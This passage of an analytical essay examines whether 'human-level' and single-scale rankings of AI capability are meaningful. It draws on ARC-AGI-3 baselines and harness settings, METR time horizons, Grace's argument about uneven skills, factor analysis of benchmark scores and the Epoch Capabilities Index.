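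The original definition may already contain a better solution. Morris and colleagues define breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so a system has a separate breadth for each level. Suppose system P is competent at 80 of 100 tasks and exceptional at 5, while system Q is competent at 60 and exceptional at 30. P is broader at the competent level, but Q is broader at the exceptional level. An evaluator could keep the grid's rows and replace its two columns with these counts, which would measure breadth by degrees without defining "mastery."

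The evaluator would still have to decide what counts as one system. AlphaZero's developers used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero would get a higher grade for breadth if the three networks counted as one system than if each counted separately.

Tools raise the same problem on a larger scale. A chatbot that can run Stockfish can produce superhuman chess moves even if it plays badly by itself. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and people use them together. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone attaches better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

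That is a difficulty for judging intelligence, but it seems harmless for judging capability, because someone who wants a chess move doesn't care which part of the system found it. It also means developers can make a broad system deeper by connecting it to narrow ones, so systems that the old scheme dismissed as weak can help make another system strong.

### Jagged profiles

Broad systems are also uneven in ways that come from the models themselves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence next to "holes" where errors are common. The holes are hard to predict, and a small change in a request's wording or format can be enough to lead to an error. In a 2023 field experiment it cites, AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A system with a high average score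 can therefore still be hard to use, because users don't know which requests it will get wrong.

By autumn 2026 the contrasts had become extreme. Genewein and colleagues list several results AI systems had produced in mathematics and computer science. One is a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can break down in finite time. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations.

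In October 2026 OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had relied on for more than 20 years. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a basic problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

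AI agents were doing less well at ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

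These results come from more than one system, so they are not strictly a single jagged profile. But one Claude model found the core algorithm of Anthropic's refutation, and another did worse than the professionals on more than half of the freelance projects.

Each project compares Fable 5.2 with a professional who does that kind of work for a living, and the projects come from different trades, so the 41.3% figure doesn't mean that the model is better than 41.3% of freelancers. An excellent animator might match the professionals on the animation projects and fail nearly all the rest. The model is probably broader than any one freelancer in the comparison, but on most of the projects it lacks the depth that a client would expect.

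If freelance projects are the list of tasks, the human-level scheme classes both the agent that scored 2.5% and Fable 5.2, which scores 41.3%, as weak. A client who relied on that label to choose between them would miss a large difference in performance. A later model that scored 51% would count as strong by the same test, although its improvement over Fable 5.2 would be far smaller than Fable 5.2's improvement over the first agent.

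A single grade for a jagged system also hides which abilities are strong, and these can change quickly. In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed mathematics among the things chatbots were still bad at. Three years later, AI's most spectacular successes were in mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggested that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model, which would have recorded this change, unlike a general label such as "Emerging AGI".

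### Matching people at everything

Well before these results, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, considered the possibility that an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). She predicted that if an AI counts as human-level only when it has every human skill, then by the time its slowest skill reaches the human level, the others will have passed it, some of them long before. She pointed out that a human-level AI built in 2015 would already have been much better than people at arithmetic.

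She concluded that the phrase is misleading. It suggests a machine that competes with humans on an even footing, but a machine at least as good as humans in every way would be one we usually think of as extremely superhuman.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose an AI has three skills that all start at zero and improve at steady rates, with human level at 100 points for each.

| | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
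|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained each year | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Score after 5 years | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Score after 10 years | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Score after 20 years | 400 | 200 | 100 |

The AI takes 20 years to match humans at everything, and by then its score in skill A is four times the human score. It has been ahead of people in that skill for 15 years, and throughout that time it has counted as weak under the human-level scheme.

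There is very good evidence that skills advance unevenly. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic decades before they did at chess, and at chess about two decades before Go. Broad models have also improved unevenly. *A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-4 at 4 and GPT-5 at 10 in mathematics, but gives both zero for storing long-term memories.

It is less clear that skills develop independently. Arithmetic, chess and Go programs were separate projects, so progress on one did little for the others. A language model's skills come from much of the same training, and a larger model usually gets better at many things at once. But Grace's conclusion doesn't depend on independence. Suppose that all three skills double every year but start at 40, 20 and 5 points. They improve at the same rate, but when skill C reaches the human level of 100, skill A is at 800. The argument fails only if all the skills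 reach the human level at about the same time.

The argument applies only to skills with plenty of room for improvement above the human level, such as chess and mathematics. Tic-tac-toe has no such room, because any attentive adult can play it perfectly and the best possible program can only draw against them. Many everyday abilities are similar, such as reading a clock or copying out an address without mistakes. A machine could do these faster or more cheaply than people, but hardly better.

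Progress in other skills might level off if a system learns them mainly by imitation, even if it's possible to surpass people at them. *AI Finds A Way* finds the best evidence of progress beyond human precedent in systems that learn from rewards, where a new strategy can succeed even if no person has ever tried it. Rewards are easiest to give when a computer can check the result, as it can with a won game or a formal proof. It is harder to reward a system for designing a better advertisement or a more comfortable house than any person has, so progress in such work might slow near the human level. Ease of checking may partly explain why AI got further in mathematics than in freelance work, but it can't explain the whole difference.

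In 2026, Genewein and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as Grace. They expect that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks," because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough. Their AGI has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks, whereas Grace had in mind a machine with the full set of human skills. A system can meet the lower requirement before its slowest skill reaches human level, so its other skills have less time to surpass that level.

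In the example, two skills out of three make a majority, so the AI counts as strong AI after 10 years instead of 20. At that point, it has twice the human score in skill A, the human score in skill B, and half the human score in skill C.

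## Whether "human level" names a definite level

The phrase "human level" leaves open how many skills a machine has to match, which people it has to match, what help each side gets and how much the machine may cost. A vague term can work well when every reading leads to the same conclusion, but in 2026 the same model was at human level on some readings and not on others.

### Which people

Companies that define AGI by comparison with humans seldom specify which humans they mean. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the definitions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average of all humanity. In some discussions, the comparison even seems to be with all humans combined.

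Readers disagree about what level "human-level" refers to. One commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, an essay urging people to drop the term, had always taken it to mean the median or perhaps the mean person. Another took it to mean anything from the 10th to the 100th percentile, so that a program for the board game Diplomacy would be human-level if it beat many players but lost to the best. The essay's author thought passing the median would be no more of a milestone than passing an IQ of 95 or 107.

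The choice of which human to compare machines with matters most where people differ widely and machines improve slowly. Chess programs of the late 1950s played like beginners, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. So for about 40 years, whether computers had reached human level at chess depended on the human used for comparison. In 1980, they played at least as well as most people who play chess, but not as well as grandmasters.

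### A test with a published baseline

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of how much these choices matter, because its makers have published a lot about how people did on it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, made it as the successor to his ARC puzzles. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of colored cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

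About ten members of the public tried each game for the first time at a testing center in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the foundation used the higher of the two middle counts.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

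level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI used. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The most it can earn on a level is 115%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the last one scores 10/15, or 67%. The total is the average over all the games.

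A system that matches the baseline everywhere scores 100%, which is a good deal higher than a typical person's score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the games "100% solvable by humans," but this is a statement about people collectively. Its records list 342 attempts on the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of the 12 who tried one of the hardest did.

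The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. On the last level of that hard game, the "median" player is the slower of the two who got there, so the supposedly typical human is the second best of 12. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. Someone who completes every level but uses 40% more actions than the baseline gets about the same score, 51%.

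The baseline has also changed. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch in March 2026 was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize soon replaced this with the median because in at least one level a player who made an unlucky early choice could no longer achieve the lowest number of actions. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but models were finishing hardly any levels then. It could matter much more for a system that finishes them all. If the second-best player needs ten actions for each level and the median player needs 14, a machine that uses 14 would have scored 51% under the old rule and would score 100% under the new one.

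Even the 48% describes a particular group of people. ARC Prize calls its testers a "small uncontrolled panel," and its two accounts of the study give different numbers of participants, 486 and 458. A group that played more video games would probably have set a higher baseline. Still, this study is better documented than the one for the previous version of the test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* calculates that the average person scored 53% or less on that version, and criticizes the version's technical report for giving little information about the 407 participants or how they were recruited. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults, which would make it clearer whom an average describes.

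### With what help

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

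Astra's score depended more on the setup than on reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none," 34 points above its best score on the standard setup. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had taken the test on the standard setup.

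OpenAI had complained about that setup in July. It found that preserving the reasoning and condensing the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without those settings, the model had to work out the game again at every move, and it lost track of its earliest moves as the record grew. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to compare models fairly. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores both with and without such settings.

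The standard setup may well be fairer for comparing one company's model with another's, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the testers in San Francisco could remember why they had made their last move. Neither setup gives people and machines the same conditions. The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time before each one, whereas testers had to stop after 30 minutes.

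The table compares each score with two possible human levels, the average tester's estimated 48% and the 100% that represents the median finisher. The November scores come from ARC Prize's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model and setup | Score | At the average tester's level? | At the median finisher's level? |
|---|---|---|---|
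| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (July) | 13.3% | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's settings (July) | 38.3% | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard (September) | 62.7% | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, adapter (September) | 99.9% | Yes | Almost |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard (November) | 70.3% | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, adapter (November) | 100.0% | Yes | Yes |

The 48% and the two July scores come from the public games, and the later scores come from private ones. The private games are harder for people too, so the average person would probably score below 48% on them. The verdicts in the third column should therefore still be correct.

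A third possible standard, the fastest tester on each level, is omitted because the scores can't be used to check it. With the adapter and its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It may well have beaten the fastest person on many of them, but level scores are capped, so they don't show how far ahead of the baseline it was.

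Which model is best also depends on the setup. ARC Prize's *Results* puts GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. On the standard setup, however, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Even the speed at which machines crossed the human range depends on the test setup. Using its own settings, OpenAI raised its score from 38.3%, below the average tester, to 99.9% in about five weeks. That left no time to argue over which human to use for comparison, as people could for decades with chess. On the standard setup, the best models still scored between the average tester and the median finisher in November.

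### At any cost, or at human cost

In the 2015 post where she discussed uneven skills, Grace also distinguished a machine that reproduces human thinking at any cost from one that does so at the price of a human. People call both "human-level AI", but she thought the first could plausibly arrive years before the second and should probably cause much less economic excitement.

ARC Prize's published costs put rough numbers on this distinction. It paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they solved. They attempted about nine games each, so an attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. If people solved 42% of the games they tried, as on the public set, each solved game cost about $35, including the bonus.

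GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, ten times the human price. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in November, scored 98.2% for about $1,500, or $27 a game, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. Grace thought the gap between her two milestones might last years. For these puzzle games, it lasted less than three months, if one ignores a difference of a couple of percentage points in score.

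"Human cost" is ambiguous too. ARC Prize notes that most of the fee pays for a person's time and willingness to take the test. It estimates that the energy a tester's brain used, priced as electricity, cost about 0.067 cents a game. By that measure, even GPT-6.2 Sol cost some 40,000 times as much as a person. An employer will care about the wage, because that is what they have to pay.

### The "AGI era"

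At a press briefing on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, reports that when journalists pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept." He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but said he personally thought it did. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived.

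The evaluators were less sure. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the model the best his group had tested. But ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, because the games in its tests have fixed rules and goals and are less open-ended than the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its index of general ability, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol.

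ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis and Brockman could all be right, since they were testing different things. ARC Prize measures how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game, and Astra was far better at that than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis combines scores from many tests and found no improvement on average. Brockman was also impressed by how fast Astra could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, which neither organization measures directly.

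They also had different standards in mind. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was sure that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but OpenAI's charter requires only that a system outperform people at most economically valuable work, so Astra could fail at a few such things and still qualify.

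A test of office work is more relevant to the charter's definition than a puzzle game or a comparison with an eight-year-old. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether AI agents can complete business tasks involving several steps and applications. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1%. A system that fails more than half of such tasks doesn't seem ready to take over most office work, but without a human baseline we can't be sure that people would do better.

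Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, criticized another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." She rightly asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" But she also said she did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. If so, she has no more basis for denying the claim than Brockman has for making it.

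A draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the live site gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed shifting figures like this on "benchmaxxing," or rerunning tests with slightly different settings to find the highest score. ARC Prize lists both numbers, the lower one for Astra's maximum reasoning effort and the higher one for a more modest setting. The complaint is fair, but these scores differ by 1.3 points, while the choice between the adapter and the standard setup changes the score by 37 points.

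### When the same score means something else

A machine can match people's scores without having the ability that the test measures in people. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces Melanie Mitchell's view that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals. It mentions, as a cautionary tale, Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans was watching his questioners, who unknowingly relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. He couldn't answer when the questioner didn't know the answer, which showed that sums used to test arithmetic in schoolchildren were testing his ability to read posture.

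In one of the best-known "human-level" results in AI, DeepMind researchers reported in 2015 that a program had learned to play Atari video games, including Breakout, at that level. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that merely changing the screen's brightness, which doesn't affect people at all, made the program play much worse. He called "human-level performance," as AI papers used it, meaningless. In his view, researchers should reserve the term for tests that require learning from few examples and coping with unfamiliar situations and new tasks.

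ARC puzzles are meant to test this, but practice can undermine the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's standard color numbering in its reasoning about a puzzle from the previous version. The prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or explained which number stood for which color. The foundation suspects that leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A model with that much practice may only have to recognize a puzzle that a person new to ARC would have to reason out.

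For the new version, the foundation therefore kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones, so Astra's score on the private games is much harder to attribute to practice. Nine years after George's complaint, a machine had matched a human baseline on a test that roughly meets his conditions. But George had only said when researchers could use the term, and the dispute in September was over how much the result proved beyond the test.

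### Hours of human work as a unit

METR uses people to measure machines without drawing a line at their level. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve of the form

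P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. If β is 0.6, a model with a horizon of four hours should succeed at 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

Horizons have grown quickly. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, as METR's David Rein discusses in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had already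 described the faster pace early that year, when METR's revised estimates implied growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold a year (a doubling every seven months) in its original estimate.

The choice of people still matters here, but less. If METR had timed beginners who took five times as long over every task, the 27 hours would become 135. Every other model's horizon would also be five times longer, so the models' order and the doubling time would stay the same. If systems were instead classified by whether they reach human level, replacing experts with beginners could turn a weak system into a strong one.

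Horizons are easy to misread, though. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it cannot do everything an employee does in 27 hours. Its horizon might also be very different for bookkeeping than for the software tasks used to measure it.

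### Clear from a distance

Someone can accept all of this and still defend the idea of a human level. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared it to a road-trip destination, which can be clear from afar and vague on arrival. A driver 500 miles from Chicago knows which way to go and that she hasn't arrived. On the outskirts, whether she is "in Chicago" depends on whether she means the city limits, the suburbs or her sister's house.

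ARC-AGI-3 fits this comparison well. When the test came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%, far below both the average tester and the median finisher. Six months later, whether models had reached human level depended on which person they were compared with and which setup was used. Forecasters and researchers could use "human level" much as the driver uses "Chicago" while machines were far below it, because its vagueness did little harm then.

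The comparison to a car nearing its destination works less well for a whole system, because a car arrives all at once, while a machine's abilities, as Grace pointed out, reach human level at different times. Even on a single test, "human level" needs a precise definition once a system gets close to it. One for ARC-AGI-3 might be "matches the median finisher, using its developer's adapter, for no more than $35 a game." Neither of OpenAI's November models quite met that definition. GPT-6.2 Sol was cheap enough but fell 1.8 points short, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% but cost about $75 a game.

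## Whether abilities can be ranked on a single scale

Defining "human level" on ARC-AGI-3 requires choosing a group of people, a setup and a price. Defining it for a whole system also requires combining performance on the puzzle games with performance on translation, bookkeeping and everything else the system might do. Calling one system "stronger" than another without naming a task raises the same problem. Both terms seem to assume that every system and every person can be placed on a single scale.

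### Kelly's objection

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay for Wired, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept." He objects to charts that run from small animals at one end to geniuses at the other, like the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He compares them to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with people on the top rung, and challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways.

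In the version of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium, Kelly grants that machines will surpass us in many dimensions but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better." He reasons that engineers always face trade-offs, so nobody can optimize everything at once. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

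His prediction that no machine will ever do everything better than we do is hard to reconcile with his claim about meaning. The prediction can only be true if "does everything better than we do" means something, and a machine that fitted that description would surely be smarter than humans.

### Supersized machines

About three weeks before Kelly's essay came out, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, parodied this kind of argument. The paper, dated April 1, gives seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many such measures, the paper argues, any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller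 on others. It concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions."

A cargo ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is larger whichever measure we choose. The parody therefore shows that having many ways to measure something does not make comparisons of it meaningless, nor does it imply that every machine will be behind on some of the measures. Kelly also supports that prediction with a separate argument about trade-offs, which the parody does not affect.

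The parody also doesn't resolve mixed cases. A four-meter bamboo pole is taller than a person but much lighter, so nobody can say which is larger without choosing between height and weight. The parody doesn't give "human-level largeness" a definite meaning either, since a ship can be larger than every person even if "human-sized" is very vague.

Physical objects can usually be ranked by overall size because taller things are usually wider and heavier too. If abilities also tend to go together, a single scale might be a good approximation, even though Kelly is right that there are many dimensions.

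### What the general factor describes

In people, abilities do go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in children's test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, lay behind it. Factor analysis in its simplest form supposes that each person has one value of *g* and that each test has a "loading," which measures how closely its scores follow *g*:

score of person *i* on test *j* = λ*ⱼ* × *gᵢ* + remainder

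Here λ*ⱼ* is the loading, scores and *g* have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the remainder is specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variance (how widely scores spread) that *g* accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 49% for arithmetic. In practice, analysts estimate the loadings from the correlations. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

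*g* is derived from differences among people. If everyone in the sample can recognize a friend's face, scores on that test don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores and the ability doesn't contribute to *g*. Yampolskiy complained that intelligence tests miss abilities no person has. Factor analysis also misses abilities that everyone has, and a machine could lack several of those without scoring lower.

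A value of *g* is useful for people because their abilities are correlated, so an employer who knows that an applicant has a large vocabulary can make a fair guess about the applicant's reasoning. An examiner could still give a machine the tests and calculate *g* for it, but a machine's skill at one task may not predict its skill at another. A calculator's skill at arithmetic, for example, is no basis for guessing its vocabulary.

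It is unclear whether *g* describes something inside each person. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* points out that virtually all the evidence for the structure of human intelligence comes from comparing people with one another. The paper reports a different structure when the same people are followed from day to day. Notes from the Circus, an essay blog, cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues in which separate abilities help one another develop, as when reading helps a child learn mathematics. In that model, test scores correlate as Spearman found, without any general ability causing the correlation.

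### The same pattern among language models

Researchers have applied these methods to AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 of the study's benchmarks. Some configurations were the same model at different reasoning settings. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, and the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

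These shares are higher than in people, partly because the models come from different years. Among children aged five to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Likewise, newer models are better than older ones at a wide range of tasks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, but 77% after he removed the trend over time. On four of the benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models from the year to March 2024 and 64% among four later ones. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, and Krakauer calls such results provisional.

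Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) concludes that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of models largely reflected each model's parameter count, which has no counterpart in human test-takers. The samples are also less varied than they look. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them modified copies of a few originals. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted their answers best.

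The number of factors depends on the analyst's rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu's rule gave one factor, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), by Zhu's account, found eight among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. As a more practical test, Zhu therefore hid the scores on one work-related benchmark and predicted them from the other 11. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. For this group of models, then, one number captures most of what the benchmarks measure.

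All ten of Krakauer's correlations were positive, even with the time trend removed. This counts against Kelly's expectation of trade-offs, at least among language models. If getting better at mathematics usually made a model worse at programming, the correlation between the two would be negative.

### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is the most ambitious attempt to rank AI systems on a single scale. It has to compare models that were often tested on different benchmarks, because developers drop benchmarks once they become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth.

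The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, then finds the values that best fit the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A benchmark's slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and the first ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Two models that have no test in common can still get comparable ratings if other models' scores link their tests.

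Epoch AI's index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the scale has no natural zero, so this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Whether the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the one from 140 to 150 depends on the shape of the curve that Epoch chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same criticism and compares the index to IQ. The size of the steps matters only to someone who wants to know how much stronger one model is than another, rather than just which is stronger.

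Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't fully capture a model's capability, but they wanted to see how far the simplest assumption would take them. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula still accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Its errors also pointed to particular strengths and weaknesses, since Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

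Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* investigates these errors. Its first component captures only about half the variance, less than in Zhu's analysis, but the data are different and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. The second component, which was barely distinguishable from chance, is higher for models that are good at working as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern that a colleague of the author identified as Claude's.

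The essay offers two explanations for the general component. There may be one underlying ability, so that anything that improves a model at one task improves it at the rest. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. If the second explanation is right, however, a developer with different priorities could build a system that doesn't fit the scale at all.

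### Chess engines and people

Epoch AI rates a model on its index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. The chess engine Stockfish can't answer questions about biology, for example, so it has no place on the index. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models that do get a rating may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

Suppose five language models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a chess test, and each get the same score on a biology test. The correlation between the tests is perfect, and one factor explains all the scores. If we add a chess engine such as Stockfish that scores 100 at chess and 0 at biology, the correlation falls to −0.25. Among hundreds of language models, one engine would hardly change the correlation, but it would still be far from the line that the others follow.

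People don't fit on Epoch's scale either. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add them in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as the early ARC tests but score close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have the opposite pattern. In Epoch's formula, a higher *C* means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the formula can't place a model above the average person on the science questions and below that person on the puzzles.

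The lab's one-number version dealt with this by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which makes the models look stronger. The fuller version gives every model and group of people four numbers instead of one. At the end of August 2026, the best models scored above every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were roughly level with skilled generalists at long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

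These placements are uncertain, because the lab had only 6% of the possible scores and had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of its ten runs put the human groups in somewhat different places. The placements also predate GPT-6 Astra by a few days, so the result for puzzles may already be out of date. But the reason for using more than one number doesn't depend on the exact placements. Some systems beat people at one thing and lose to them at another, and we can't use a common factor among language models to decide which matters more.

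### Better at everything

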